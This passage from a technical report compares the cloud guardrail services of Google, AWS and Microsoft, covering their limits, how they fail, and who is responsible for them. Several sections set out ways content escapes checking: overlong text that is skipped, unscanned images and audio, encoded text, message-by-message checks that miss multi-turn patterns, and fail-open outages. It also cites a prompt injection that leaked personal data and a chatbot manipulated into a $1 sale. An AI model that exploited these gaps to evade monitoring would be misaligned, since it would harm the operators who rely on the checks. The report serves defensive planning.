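| Any file or image | 4 MB | Model Armor skips it |

A skipped check gets the status EXECUTION_SKIPPED, while text that passes gets NO_MATCH_FOUND. An application can distinguish the two only if its developer wrote code to do so. The limit for sensitive data is measured in bytes, so text in a script that needs several bytes per character reaches it in fewer characters than English does.

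These limits have grown quickly. In June 2025, Model Armor's limit for detecting prompt attacks was 2,000 tokens. Google Cloud said that detection was less accurate for longer text, but that the service returned no error. According to the Google Cloud release notes, the limit rose to 10,000 tokens that July, when Model Armor also began to report skipped checks, and to 65,536 on August 25, 2026. Guides and test results that mention the lower limits describe an older version of the service.

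A skipped check can also hide a violation. Exclusion rules, available in preview since September 2026, list words or patterns that Model Armor shouldn't flag. Model Armor applies these rules only to the first 130,000 tokens. If a filter finds a violation in a longer text and no rule excludes it within that part, the filter returns EXECUTION_SKIPPED, because Model Armor can't confirm how the rules apply to the full text. An application that accepts every skipped text could therefore let through a violation that a filter had found. A separate message field gives the reason for the skip.

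Microsoft lists excessive text length as one cause of a "400 Bad Request" error from Prompt Shields. Foundry returns the same error code when it blocks a prompt, so a developer who uses both services shouldn't count every 400 error as an attack.

Splitting a long text into parts avoids the length limits, but the detector then judges each part without the others.

### Languages

According to AWS's *Languages supported by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, guardrails are ineffective in unsupported languages. AWS has tuned and tested the filters for some supported languages and only tested them for others. This distinction doesn't show how accurate the filters are in each language.

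Google Cloud has tested Model Armor's filters for harmful content and prompt attacks in English, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese, German, Mandarin Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Microsoft trained and tested Prompt Shields on the same languages except Korean. Both companies say their filters may work in other languages, but with varying quality. If a customer writes to the bank's assistant in Polish, the filters will still run and return a result, but the bank has less reason to trust it.

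An unofficial copy of Microsoft's *Language support* lists the detectors for groundedness, protected material and one type of custom category as working only in English. A bank that answers German customers from German documents would therefore need another way to check that the documents support the answers.

Model Armor customers have to turn on multi-language detection, either in the template or in each request. The application can name the language or let Model Armor detect it. Until February 2026, Model Armor skipped the check if the named language didn't match the one it detected. It now uses the named language without verifying it. Naming the wrong language may therefore make the check less accurate, which is harder to notice than a skipped check.

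### Regions

Some customers must have their data processed within a particular country or region. Model Armor can enforce this, but some of its filters depend on services that might process the data elsewhere. The table combines Google Cloud's *Feature availability for templates by region* with a later release note that added two filters in Melbourne.

| Region, with data residency enforced | Harmful content and prompt attacks | Sensitive data | Malicious links | Child-abuse material | Multi-language detection |
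|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU and US regions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| London, Tokyo, Singapore, Mumbai, Toronto, Melbourne | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Seoul | No | Yes | No | No | No |

Model Armor's child-abuse filter is the only one that customers can't turn off, but it isn't available to customers who keep their data in the UK. Customers who keep their data in Japan can't use multi-language detection, even though Google Cloud has tested the filters in Japanese. Since August 2026, customers have been able to get the missing features by letting Google Cloud process their data in other jurisdictions.

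The basic sensitive data mode also varies by region. According to Google Cloud's *Sanitize prompts and responses*, it detects US social security and individual taxpayer numbers only in US regions, so a European branch with American customers would need the advanced mode.

### Images, files and recordings

Bedrock and Model Armor can both check images, but their limits differ. The Bedrock figures come from AWS's *Block harmful images with content filters*, and the Model Armor figures come from Google Cloud.

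| | Bedrock content filters | Model Armor (preview) |
|---|---|---|
| Formats | PNG, JPEG | PNG, JPEG, BMP |
| Maximum size | 4 MB | 4 MB |
| Images per request | 20 | 1 |
| Text together with an image | Accepted | Not supported in one request |
| Where available | 4 regions, plus 8 in preview | The US and EU multi-regions |

Bedrock's content filters evaluate only the first 100 words of text in an image, so two-thirds of a photographed 300-word letter would go unchecked. AWS lists this limit but doesn't mention a warning when an image exceeds it. Model Armor makes one problem easier to diagnose by reporting FAILURE when an application sends an image to a regional endpoint that doesn't support images.

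On Bedrock, image checks are off until the customer selects them for each category. In the eight preview regions, which include London and Ireland, they cover hate, insults, sexual content and violence but not misconduct or prompt attacks. AWS's sample code also sets misconduct and prompt attacks to check text only, so a developer in Virginia who copied it would miss two image checks that are available there.

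Model Armor can read text in PDF, Word, PowerPoint, Excel, CSV and plain text files. The application must declare the file type, or the request fails. Model Armor doesn't examine images inside a file. It can detect sensitive data in a file but can't redact it.

Model Armor does not support audio or video. AWS says Bedrock's content filters cover text and images, but not images with embedded video. The filters can check speech in a recording if it is transcribed first, but the text they check will include any transcription errors.

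### Encoded text and earlier messages

Model Armor doesn't decode text in Base64, hexadecimal, URL encoding or a cipher. It checks the encoded text as is, so a clean result isn't evidence that the decoded text is safe. Microsoft's Prompt Shields checks for encoding attacks, but it may not decode everything it receives.

Model Armor also checks each prompt and response without the rest of the conversation. Google Cloud tells developers to send only the user's latest message, without the chat history or system prompt. Kong makes gateways for traffic between applications and models, and its guide *AI GCP Model Armor* says that combining several messages reduces accuracy.

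Foundry, too, checks the latest user message in a chat request. Bedrock lets developers use input tags to include or exclude the conversation history. Including it gives the filters more context, but they must reprocess old messages at each turn.

### Model calls outside the check

Google Cloud's built-in connection between Gemini and Model Armor covers only calls made through the generateContent method. It also excludes documents such as PDFs, which the application must send to Model Armor separately (Google Cloud, *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*). On Bedrock, embedding models and the bedrock-mantle endpoint don't support guardrails.

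If a Gemini request names a Model Armor template, that template replaces the project's floor settings, and Gemini's own configurable safety filters don't run. A developer who names an older template that falls below the floor could therefore get weaker protection than one who names none. A request that names a template and also includes settings for Gemini's safety filters returns an error.

### An insurance claim checked by Model Armor

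In this invented example, an insurance assistant calls Model Armor directly, using the EU multi-region with all filters on. A policyholder who was injured in a car accident uploads a 200-page hospital file (a 3 MB PDF) and a voice recording, then asks several questions in the chat. The PDF contains 40 links, a dozen scanned pages of handwritten notes and about 400,000 characters (100,000 tokens) of English text.

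| Material | Coverage | What the application learns |
|---|---|---|
| PDF text, for sensitive data | Checked | A normal result |
| PDF text, for prompt attacks and harmful content | Partly checked | A violation if the filter finds one, otherwise EXECUTION_SKIPPED |
| Links in the PDF | Checked | A normal result |
| Scanned pages in the PDF | Unchecked | Google Cloud mentions no specific warning |
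| Voice recording | Unchecked | Model Armor has no file type for audio |
| Each chat message | Checked | A normal result |
| The chat as a whole | Unchecked | Model Armor keeps no history to check |

The PDF is small enough for Model Armor to accept and short enough for the sensitive data filter. But the filters for prompt attacks and harmful content cover only 65,536 tokens, or about 130 of the 200 pages. The insurer could split the file in two so that these filters check all the text.

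To have the scanned pages filtered, the insurer could extract them and send each one as an image in its own request, or convert them to text first. It could also transcribe the recording. Until it has dealt with both, the assistant may receive material from them that no filter has examined.

The chat is harder to fix. Suppose the policyholder writes, "The adjuster who rejected my claim is Dana Reed," and four messages later asks, "What time does she leave the office?" Neither message is threatening on its own, but a person reading both might be concerned. Model Armor checks each message separately. If the assistant replies, "Usually around six," Model Armor checks that reply without the question. The insurer would need a separate review of whole conversations to notice the pattern.

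If the insurer sent the PDF to Gemini through the built-in connection and made no separate call to Model Armor, Model Armor would check none of the file, not even the text.

### Checking a response while the user reads it

Many applications stream responses, showing the text while the model is still generating it. The customer must either delay the text until it is checked or show it before the check is complete.

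Bedrock guardrails can check a streamed response in two ways, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*. Synchronous mode, the default, holds back each part of the response until the guardrail has checked it. Asynchronous mode sends each part immediately and checks it in the background. When the guardrail finds a violation, it blocks the parts that follow, but the user may already have seen the harmful text. The developer selects the mode in the request. AWS's *GuardrailStreamConfiguration* (2026) lists the same choice for Bedrock's Converse calls.

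Suppose a response arrives in eight parts and the fifth contains something the guardrail should stop.

| Problem in the fifth part | Synchronous | Asynchronous |
|---|---|---|
| A threat | The user sees parts one to four | The user may see part five, and perhaps more, before the guardrail blocks the rest |
| A phone number that the guardrail should mask | The user sees a label instead of the number | The user sees the number, because this mode can't mask |

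The second row matters most to a company that relies on masking. If a developer changes the mode to make the assistant feel faster, masking stops, even though the guardrail's settings are unchanged. Synchronous mode has a smaller drawback. If the guardrail blocks the fifth part of an answer, the user has already read the first four.

Model Armor has offered streaming checks as a finished product since July 2026. Buffered mode collects all the parts of a text and checks them together, subject to the usual token limits. Real-time mode checks each part separately as it arrives, so a customer should test what happens when an account number or sentence is split across two parts. This mode can handle a text of any total length, as long as each part is within the limits. Neither mode accepts files or images, and neither can redact sensitive data.

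When an application calls Model Armor directly, its code determines whether users wait for the result. A gateway may make that choice for the application. Kong warns that with its plug-in, users may briefly see unsafe text in a streamed response before the response is cut off. Kong also recommends turning off Model Armor's floor settings if they conflict with the plug-in, partly because the floor settings fail in streaming mode. A team that did this would remove the organisation's baseline from its Gemini calls and rely on the gateway's template instead.

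Microsoft's options are less clear. Its *Standard Protocol Mode gRPC API Reference* describes an interface for analysing text and images either all at once or as they arrive, but does not establish how Foundry's own guardrails handle a stream. A Foundry user may read the start of a response before the filter blocks the rest. A company that can't accept this could have its application hold the whole response until the check is finished.

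### When a check does not complete

A detector may be unavailable, take too long or reject a request because the customer has exceeded a quota, which leaves the application without a verdict. A system that fails open then lets the content through, and one that fails closed blocks it.

Failing open and failing closed both have drawbacks. Suppose the bank's detector is down for ten minutes while its assistant receives 50 messages a minute, 1% of them harmful. Failing open would let about five harmful messages reach the model unchecked, while failing closed would block those five and about 495 harmless ones.

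For customers who use the built-in Gemini connection, Google Cloud has chosen to fail open during outages. If Model Armor is unreachable, has an internal error or isn't available in the region, Gemini processes the request without the check, even if the customer selected "Inspect and block". A missing template, however, makes the request fail, and "Inspect and block" still reports permission and quota problems. Customers therefore get clearer signs of their own configuration mistakes than of an outage at Google Cloud.

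Promptfoo's *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor*, a guide from a maker of AI testing tools, points out that a normal response from Gemini doesn't prove that Model Armor checked anything. It advises customers to turn on Cloud Logging and count skipped or failed checks separately from clean results. Otherwise, an outage could be mistaken for a day with few violations.

An application that calls Model Armor directly receives more information and has more responsibility. Google Cloud defines one field that shows whether any filter found a violation and another that shows whether the filters ran. The table is based on those definitions.

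| Did any filter find a violation? | Did the filters run? | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| NO_MATCH_FOUND | SUCCESS | All filters ran and found nothing |
| NO_MATCH_FOUND | PARTIAL | Some filters ran and found nothing, but others were skipped or failed |
| NO_MATCH_FOUND | FAILURE | No filter completed a check |
| MATCH_FOUND | PARTIAL | At least one filter found a violation, and others were skipped or failed |

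A developer who reads only the first field would treat the first three rows alike and let all three messages through, so the application would fail open without anyone choosing that behavior.

A configuration error can produce a partial result. According to Google Cloud, the sensitive data filter may return an error or be skipped if its template is in a different region from the Model Armor endpoint or the service lacks the right permissions. The other filters can still run, so the assistant might block insults without checking for account numbers.

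Quotas can stop checks during busy periods. Model Armor allows each project 1,200 requests a minute by default, shared among all the project's applications. An assistant that checks every prompt and response separately uses two requests per exchange, so it reaches the quota at 600 exchanges a minute, or fewer if it also checks files. AWS's *Quotas* lists a default of 1,500 InvokeGuardrailChecks calls a minute for each account and region, and AWS may reject a sudden burst below that limit. Prompt Shields returns a "429 Too Many Requests" error when a customer exceeds its rate limit.

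All three providers recommend exponential backoff, which means retrying after increasingly long waits. This helps with brief problems, but a chat user can't wait forever, so the developer must also decide when to stop retrying and what to do then. Google Cloud's *Best practices for scaling and high traffic* suggests a fallback or "temporarily bypassing certain checks while logging the failure". The log will help the bank find the unchecked messages later, but it won't stop them from reaching the model.

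Gateways add another place where someone decides whether unscanned content gets through. LiteLLM is open-source software that passes requests from applications to models. According to an unofficial copy of LiteLLM's *Model Armor*, the gateway by default blocks attachments it can't have scanned, such as files over 4 MB. Setting fail_on_error to "false" lets them through unscanned. The default also blocks attachments sent as links to stored files, because the gateway never receives their contents. A team might change the setting to get linked attachments working and let oversized files through as well.

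The bank can make a different choice for each task. If the detector is down, an assistant that only gives branch opening hours could reasonably continue without it. An agent that can send email or change account records should stop before it acts, or wait for staff to approve the action.

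## Who is responsible for what

When a guardrail misses an attack or stops running during an outage, someone has to fix the fault and may have to compensate the people harmed, though these duties can fall to different parties. Cloud companies and industry groups have published frameworks that divide the duties between providers and customers. These frameworks help with planning but aren't binding, and the contracts and laws that are binding may assign a duty differently.

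The frameworks build on shared responsibility, the division of security duties between a cloud provider and its customer. According to SiliconANGLE's *Beyond shared responsibility* (2026), the vendor secured the cloud itself and customers had to secure what they put in it, though early customers often assumed that the vendor would protect whatever they stored. Responsibility for a guardrail is harder to divide this way, because the provider's detectors run on the customer's settings.

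### Microsoft's three layers

Microsoft divides an AI application into three layers. The platform layer runs the model and needs a safety system that filters harmful inputs and outputs. The application layer is the product around the model. It needs its own safety system to inspect what the application adds to prompts and exchanges with plug-ins and data sources. The usage layer covers how people use the product, including their access, the policies they follow and their understanding of the risks. Whoever performs a task is generally responsible for its security, although a provider may let customers configure some controls.

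The division of tasks depends on what the customer buys. The table combines these layers with the duties in Microsoft's *Artificial Intelligence overview*.

| | Infrastructure (IaaS) | Platform (PaaS) | Finished software (SaaS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | A bank runs its own model on rented computers | A bank builds an assistant on Azure OpenAI | A bank buys Microsoft 365 Copilot |
| Running the AI platform | Bank | Microsoft | Microsoft |
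| Application safety system | Bank | Bank | Microsoft |
| Access, staff training and policies | Bank | Bank | Bank |

Customers who configure their own guardrails are usually in the middle column. Microsoft runs a safety system for the platform, and the customer needs another for the application. Microsoft suggests building the application's system with Azure AI Content Safety, but Foundry's guardrails use the same classifiers. If a classifier misses a threat, both systems can miss it, and the division into three layers doesn't show who is responsible.

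Microsoft recommends starting with finished software, moving to a platform only if the software doesn't meet the need, and building custom models only with deep expertise. This is reasonable advice for a small insurer without security specialists, though it also favours Microsoft's own Copilot products. Even with finished software, the insurer has to train its staff, review the output and work out which laws apply.

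### Google's and Amazon's positions

Under Google Cloud's *Shared responsibility*, Google secures its infrastructure and platform. Customers secure their applications, manage access, watch for incidents and comply with the laws that apply to their use. The page doesn't mention content filters, but Chuvakin and Urena's *Best Practices for Securely Deploying AI on Google Cloud* lists protecting prompts and responses under best practices for customers. This is consistent with Model Armor, which customers have to enable and configure themselves.

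Google Cloud also uses the term "shared fate", meaning that it offers customers tools and advice to help them with their part. Customers who build and train their own models still take on a large share of the responsibility.

AWS applies its general cloud responsibility model to Bedrock. *Security, Guardrails, and Observability in Amazon Bedrock* distinguishes security "of the cloud", which is AWS's job, from security "in the cloud". According to AWS's *Data protection*, customers are responsible for the security configuration of the services they use. *Incident response in Amazon Bedrock* assigns incidents in the Bedrock service itself to AWS and those on the customer's side to the customer. AWS would therefore deal with an outage of its detectors, while a customer such as a bank would deal with a leak caused by a missing input tag.

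The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, noted in May 2026 that AWS had published no shared responsibility model for AI. AWS does not appear to have published one since. It does have related guidance:

- The AWS AI Security Framework, which AWS introduced on May 15, 2026, matches security controls to the use case, the layer and the phase of a project.
- A reference architecture from AWS (2026) points customers to a matrix that defines the security scope of different generative AI uses.
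- AWS's *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* classifies agents by how independently they act.

These documents help a customer choose protections. They aren't presented as a division of duties between the customer and AWS.

### CoSAI's five layers

CoSAI is a project of OASIS Open, a standards organisation. CoSAI's *Who's Responsible When AI Goes Wrong* describes how the cloud provider blames the customer and the application team blames the model. To solve this, CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) calls for exactly one accountable party per component. The framework's tables also name parties that are "responsible" or give "support". In the management scheme the framework borrows, the responsible party does the work and the accountable party answers for the result.

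The framework has five layers. CoSAI classifies Bedrock, Azure AI Services and Google's Vertex AI as managed platforms and divides the responsibilities on them as follows.

| Layer | Customer | Provider |
|---|---|---|
| Business and usage | Governance, compliance, user training | Usage monitoring, administrative tools |
| Information | Data governance, privacy controls | Identity systems, encryption, certifications |
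| Application | Design, safety systems, secure integration | Development tools, deployment infrastructure |
| Platform | Choice of model, fine-tuning decisions | Computing, access to models, "basic guardrails" |
| Model provider | Evaluating models and vendors | The models themselves |

CoSAI's table covers guardrails in two rows. The provider supplies basic guardrails, and the customer is responsible for the application's safety systems. CoSAI doesn't define the boundary between them. If a bank sets AWS's hate filter to High strength, for example, the filter could belong in either row.

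### A prompt injection that exposes personal data

CoSAI tests the framework on a public-facing chatbot. A prompt injection gets past the chatbot's guardrails and exposes personal data from a connected database. CoSAI assigns accountability to four parties.

| Party | Accountable for |
|---|---|
| Model provider | The model's susceptibility to prompt injection, and documenting its known weaknesses |
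| Cloud platform provider | Infrastructure protections that limit the damage, such as keeping customers' processes separate |
| Application developer | Guardrails, input validation and limits on the data the chatbot can reach |
| Deploying organisation | Classifying the data, defining what the chatbot may access, and responding to incidents |

A bank that builds its own assistant fills the last two roles, so it is responsible for most of the defences that could have prevented the leak.

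This works well when the customer made the mistake. The bank's developers are at fault if they left out the input tags, so that Bedrock's prompt attack filter never ran. They are also at fault if the assistant could read every customer's record when it needed only the current user's. Restricting that access would have limited the leak even if every filter had missed the attack, so CoSAI is right to include data access as well as guardrails.

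The division works less well when the classifier is at fault. Suppose the developers placed the tags correctly, chose High strength and tested the filter, but AWS's classifier still missed the injected text. CoSAI makes AWS accountable for infrastructure and the model's developer accountable for the model, but neither entry covers the classifier. The bank remains accountable for the guardrail, even though it can't inspect or repair the classifier, which AWS updates automatically.

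### Inconsistencies in CoSAI's tables

Elsewhere in the framework, CoSAI makes a different party accountable for filtering.

| CoSAI's entry | Accountable party |
|---|---|
| Content filtering and moderation | Model provider |
| Model safety and security systems | Model provider |
| Model safety prompts, or built-in guardrails | Model provider |
| Application safety systems | Application developer |
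| Application-level guardrails, in the prompt injection case | Application developer |

The entries partly cover different things. A model's developer can be responsible for the refusals it trained into the model, and an application's developer can be responsible for the guardrail it configured. The entries would not conflict if "content filtering" meant only the model's own refusals.

The content filtering row doesn't support that reading, because it makes the deploying organisation "responsible" for the work, and a bank can't train another company's model. It also gives the cloud platform only a supporting role. If a bank on Bedrock used an Anthropic model with AWS's hate filter, the row, taken literally, would make Anthropic accountable for a filter that AWS built and the bank configured. The row makes more sense for Gemini on Google Cloud, where one company supplies both the model and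 the filters.

CoSAI also marks the customer's part of the information, application and platform layers as "shared" on managed platforms. This need not contradict the rule of one accountable party, since a layer can contain several components with different owners. But other entries do conflict with the rule:

- CoSAI marks the documents that an application retrieves for the model as "shared" on managed platforms, although they are a single type of input.
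- Its list of evidence names two accountable parties for each of the same three layers.
- For the most autonomous agents, the agent platform's provider and the application's developer share accountability for the agent's behaviour.

The summary matrix is even less reliable. It labels the provider's part "provider-managed" in every layer and for every type of service, including rented infrastructure on which the customer runs the model. In CoSAI's key, that label means the provider owns and operates the layer. On managed platforms, the business layer is also labelled "customer-owned", which means the customer has full accountability and the provider offers no default controls. These two labels contradict each other, so the detailed list of duties is a better guide.

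A bank could avoid most of these problems by dividing filtering according to who can change each part.

| Part of the defence | Who can change it on a managed platform |
|---|---|
| The model's trained refusals | The model's developer |
| The detector's accuracy and updates | The cloud provider |
| The choice of filters and thresholds | The customer, within the provider's limits |
| The response to a verdict | The platform or the customer, depending on how the application calls the guardrail |
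| The data and tools the model can reach | The customer |

CoSAI advises organisations to put responsibility matrices into their vendor contracts, and a table like this one could be used. The bank would also need evidence that each party had done its part. CoSAI suggests asking a cloud provider for at least an independent audit report on its controls, a summary of penetration tests and commitments on incident response. None of these would necessarily show how many prompt injections the filter misses.

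### The Cloud Security Alliance's controls

The Cloud Security Alliance, another industry body, starts from controls instead of components. Its AI Controls Matrix has 18 domains, from auditing to device management. The alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) gives guidance for all providers, then for companies that develop models. Other roles include application providers and orchestrated service providers, which connect models to other services.

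Several companies can therefore have the same duty, each for its own part. One control requires independent assessments at least once a year, and under the guidance, providers should also conduct them after significant changes. Under CoSAI's approach, a bank might argue with AWS over who is accountable for content filtering. The Alliance's approach avoids that argument because each provider would have its own components assessed.

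The matrix is less helpful for dividing responsibility between roles. In the audit domain, much of the guidance for model providers repeats the shared text. The guidance on planning assessments adds only that model providers should focus on matters such as training data, bias and robustness. A bank could use CoSAI's layers to name an owner for each part and the Alliance's controls to decide what evidence to request from that owner.

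Neither framework can make a provider pay for a missed attack. CoSAI explicitly leaves liability and enforcement to contracts, regulation and an organisation's own policies.

### What AWS's contract requires

The AWS Customer Agreement (AWS, 2026), last updated on June 1, puts most of the risk on the customer. The customer is responsible for its content, for what its users do with the service, and for "properly configuring and using the Services". AWS promises reasonable measures to help secure the content, but offers its services "as is", without a warranty that they will be free of errors. AWS therefore promises no detection rate for guardrails under the standard agreement.

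The agreement also limits what a customer could recover. Neither side is liable for indirect damages or lost profits. Other liability can't exceed what the customer paid in the preceding 12 months for the services that caused the problem. If a bank paid $60,000 for Bedrock in that period and a missed attack cost it $400,000, the bank could recover at most $60,000, and only after establishing that AWS was liable.

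If a third party sues AWS over the bank's use of the service, the bank has to defend AWS and cover its losses, and the $60,000 cap doesn't apply to that obligation. In return, AWS defends customers against claims that its services infringe intellectual property rights. These standard terms apply only as far as the law allows, and a large bank may negotiate better ones.

AWS is more explicit about the limits of filtering in its terms for WorkMail, its email service. Under those terms, customers acknowledge that the spam filter will probably catch some legitimate email and miss some unwanted email, including messages with viruses. A guardrail makes the same two kinds of error.

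Customers must also follow rules on use. The AWS responsible AI policy (2025) prohibits customers from using AWS AI services, or allowing others to use them, for intentional deception or to violate people's privacy. A bank that knew its public assistant was helping fraudsters and did nothing could therefore breach the policy even if it had no bad intent itself.

A customer that uses another company's model on Bedrock may also have to accept that company's terms. Under the terms for Anthropic's models in AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, Anthropic is responsible for complying with the laws that apply to providing the service, and the customer is responsible for complying with the laws that apply to using it. Customers and their users must also follow Anthropic's usage policy.

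Microsoft's terms prohibit customers from intentionally circumventing the safety filters in Microsoft 365 Copilot. A security team that wants to try jailbreaks on Copilot should first check what testing its contract allows.

### The provider's own abuse monitoring

Cloud providers also monitor for customers who break their terms, and this monitoring is separate from the customer's guardrail. The bank's guardrail might stop an assistant from discussing investments, for example, but such discussions don't violate AWS's rules. A customer can't assume that its own settings determine what the provider examines. On Foundry, permission to switch off filters doesn't exempt a customer from abuse monitoring.

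According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS may use automated detectors to find violations of its own terms or those of a model's developer. If AWS finds a possible violation, it may email the customer for information. It can suspend access to a model, or to all of Bedrock, if the customer breaks the terms or doesn't reply. The email goes to the address on the AWS account, so a bank that doesn't monitor that address could lose its assistant.

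AWS treats child sexual abuse material separately. If it detects what appears to be such material in an image, it may block the request, store and review the image, and report it to the authorities. The customer may also have its own legal duties.

The rules on storing and reading customers' prompts changed several times in 2026. In April, AWS described abuse detection as "fully automated", with no human review. In June, InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that customers using two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, had to let AWS send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic. Anthropic would keep this data for 30 days and could have people review it. That month, AWS also described a mode that allowed AWS to share data with model providers.

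By October, AWS had replaced that arrangement. AWS's *Data retention* states that the company does not share customers' content with model providers and carries out any human review itself. A customer's retention mode now determines which models the customer can use.

| Mode | What the customer allows | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | No retention | Available, nothing retained | Unavailable |
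| default | The model's usual policy | Available, nothing retained | Unavailable |
| aws_review | Retention and human review by AWS | Available, nothing retained | Available, retained for up to 30 days |

For Fable 5, AWS keeps all traffic for automated checks, and its staff may review what a classifier flags. For most OpenAI models on Bedrock, it keeps only the flagged traffic. Some customers can get exemptions. For example, one programme gives eligible companies zero retention for Fable 5 until December 31, 2026.

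A bank can prohibit retention across its organisation, but its developers lose access to Fable 5 unless Anthropic approves an exemption. If the bank allows retention, it needs to know whether AWS keeps prompts as the user wrote them or after a guardrail has masked account numbers. AWS doesn't explain this in its documentation on retention or abuse detection, so the bank should ask before it sends personal data to the model.

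### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act assigns duties by role. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system in its work. A bank that builds an assistant on Bedrock and offers it under its own name is likely to be both a provider and a deployer, even though another company trained the model.

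| Role | In this example | Main duties now in force |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | The model's developer | Document the model, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content |
| Provider of an AI system | The bank, as builder | Make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious |
| Deployer | The bank, as user | Disclose certain uses, such as deepfakes and emotion recognition |

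Everyone must also avoid the practices that the Act prohibits, such as certain kinds of harmful manipulation.

Developers of the most powerful models have additional duties, including testing for serious risks and reporting serious incidents. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) explains that the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. This threshold is based on training, so it is the same whether a bank uses the model to summarise leaflets or gives it access to customer accounts. Ansari cites Kontosis, who argues that the Act leaves largely unresolved who is accountable for harm at the deployment stage.

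None of the duties in the table specifically requires a content filter. Filters are more relevant to high-risk systems, such as those that assess a person's creditworthiness. Providers of these systems will have to manage risks and ensure accuracy and security. Deployers will have to follow the instructions for use, assign human oversight and monitor the system. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law had postponed these duties to December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028, depending on the system.

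Article 25 will also require the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with companies that supply its components or services, covering the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. A bank that relied on a cloud guardrail in its credit-scoring system could use this rule to ask for test results. An assistant that only answers questions about opening hours wouldn't normally be high-risk, so the bank would have less leverage over the guardrail's supplier.

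### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A Canadian case shows who may be held responsible when a chatbot gives a user wrong information. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that he could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to a web page where the airline stated that it didn't give the reduction after travel. Moffatt bought tickets and applied for the reduced fare, but Air Canada refused.

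In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (February 2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. It held that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the website against another. Air Canada had to pay $650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of $812.02.

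CoSAI cites the case as an example of consumer protection, although it calls the tribunal a court. The passenger didn't have to find out which of the airline's suppliers was at fault. Air Canada was the only respondent, so the tribunal didn't consider whether a software supplier should share the cost. It also had no information on how the chatbot worked. The decision therefore doesn't show how a court would divide a loss among a model's developer, a cloud provider and a bank.

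The wrong answer also contained nothing that filters for hate, violence or prompt attacks are meant to block. A contextual grounding check might have stopped it if the airline had supplied the right page as the source. Because the tribunal asked whether the airline had taken reasonable care, a company in the same position today might want records showing how it tested its assistant.

The outcome could differ when the user deceives the chatbot. CoSAI describes a customer who manipulated a car dealership's chatbot into agreeing to sell a Chevrolet Tahoe for $1. That customer would find it much harder than Moffatt to claim they honestly relied on the answer. The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions don't bind other courts, so another court could reach a different decision even in a case closer to Moffatt's.

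### Arguments about where the duty should lie

One argument for giving providers more responsibility is that only they can fix a detector. They see how it performs across many customers, and one improvement protects all of them. A customer such as a small insurer can test a few hundred prompts, but it can't retrain the detector or find out why it failed. If the contract caps the provider's liability at a year's fees, the provider has less financial reason to prevent a rare but expensive failure.

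Providers also share responsibility for some customer configuration errors, because the design of their services affects how many mistakes customers make. Microsoft's severity labels contradict its descriptions, and its default guardrail doesn't check documents for attacks. On Bedrock, missing tags disable the prompt attack filter without warning.

The launch of Fable 5 led to a similar complaint. Securosis' *AWS Destroyed the Value Proposition for Bedrock* accepts that customers own their configuration, but objects that AWS introduced the data-sharing setting without warning. A single call could change the setting for a whole account. At launch, AWS published instructions for turning sharing on, but it didn't publish guidance for blocking it until later. AWS has since stopped describing the arrangement as sharing with model providers. That answers part of the complaint, but not the objection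 about notice, since security teams can't control a setting before they know it exists.

Heim and colleagues, cited by Ansari, go further and propose that cloud providers keep records, verify information and help enforce public rules on developers of advanced AI. Providers handle both the training and everyday use of many models, so similar duties could also cover use. But Ansari points out that checking huge numbers of small automated requests is much harder than checking a few long training runs.

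There are also good reasons to leave much of the responsibility with customers. A provider can't know whether a violent passage is a threat, an insurance claim or a letter that a fraud team is investigating. The customer decides which database the assistant can read and whether the application acts on the guardrail's results. A provider that had to pay for every missed attack would probably make its filters stricter, which would block more of customers' harmless messages.

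More monitoring would also reduce privacy. To detect misuse that is visible only across many conversations, a provider may have to store them and let staff read some. Ansari cites Bernabei and colleagues on the privacy obstacles to this kind of oversight, which are greater for individual requests than for training runs. Stricter duties for cloud platforms would not cover models that people run on their own computers.

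These arguments support making each party responsible for what it controls. The customer should answer for what the assistant can reach, which filters it uses and what happens after a filter returns a verdict, because nobody else can make those decisions for a particular application. The provider should answer for the accuracy of its detectors, for clear documentation and for warning customers before an important change, but it need not guarantee that a detector catches everything. Requiring the provider to publish the detection rate and false positive rate of each detector version would cost less than full liability and would give customers figures for setting their thresholds.

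## What comparative tests have measured

Providers publish few detection rates or false positive rates for their filters, so most available figures come from outside testers. Palo Alto Networks Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* compares three cloud platforms without naming them. Wavestone's *Benchmark of AI guardrails solutions* covers the services of AWS, Microsoft and Google Cloud. Two other tests use less common material. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses rules from fields such as finance and law, and *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) uses Southeast Asian languages. The most recent of the five tests, *Inside AI Guardrails* (Sendín, 2026), is in Dutch.

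| Test | Cloud services | Settings | Material | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 42, before March 10, 2025 | Three, unnamed | Strictest | 1,000 harmless and 123 malicious prompts | Share blocked |
| Wavestone, undated | Bedrock, Azure, Model Armor | Default | Public prompts, a third of them malicious | F1 score, share blocked |
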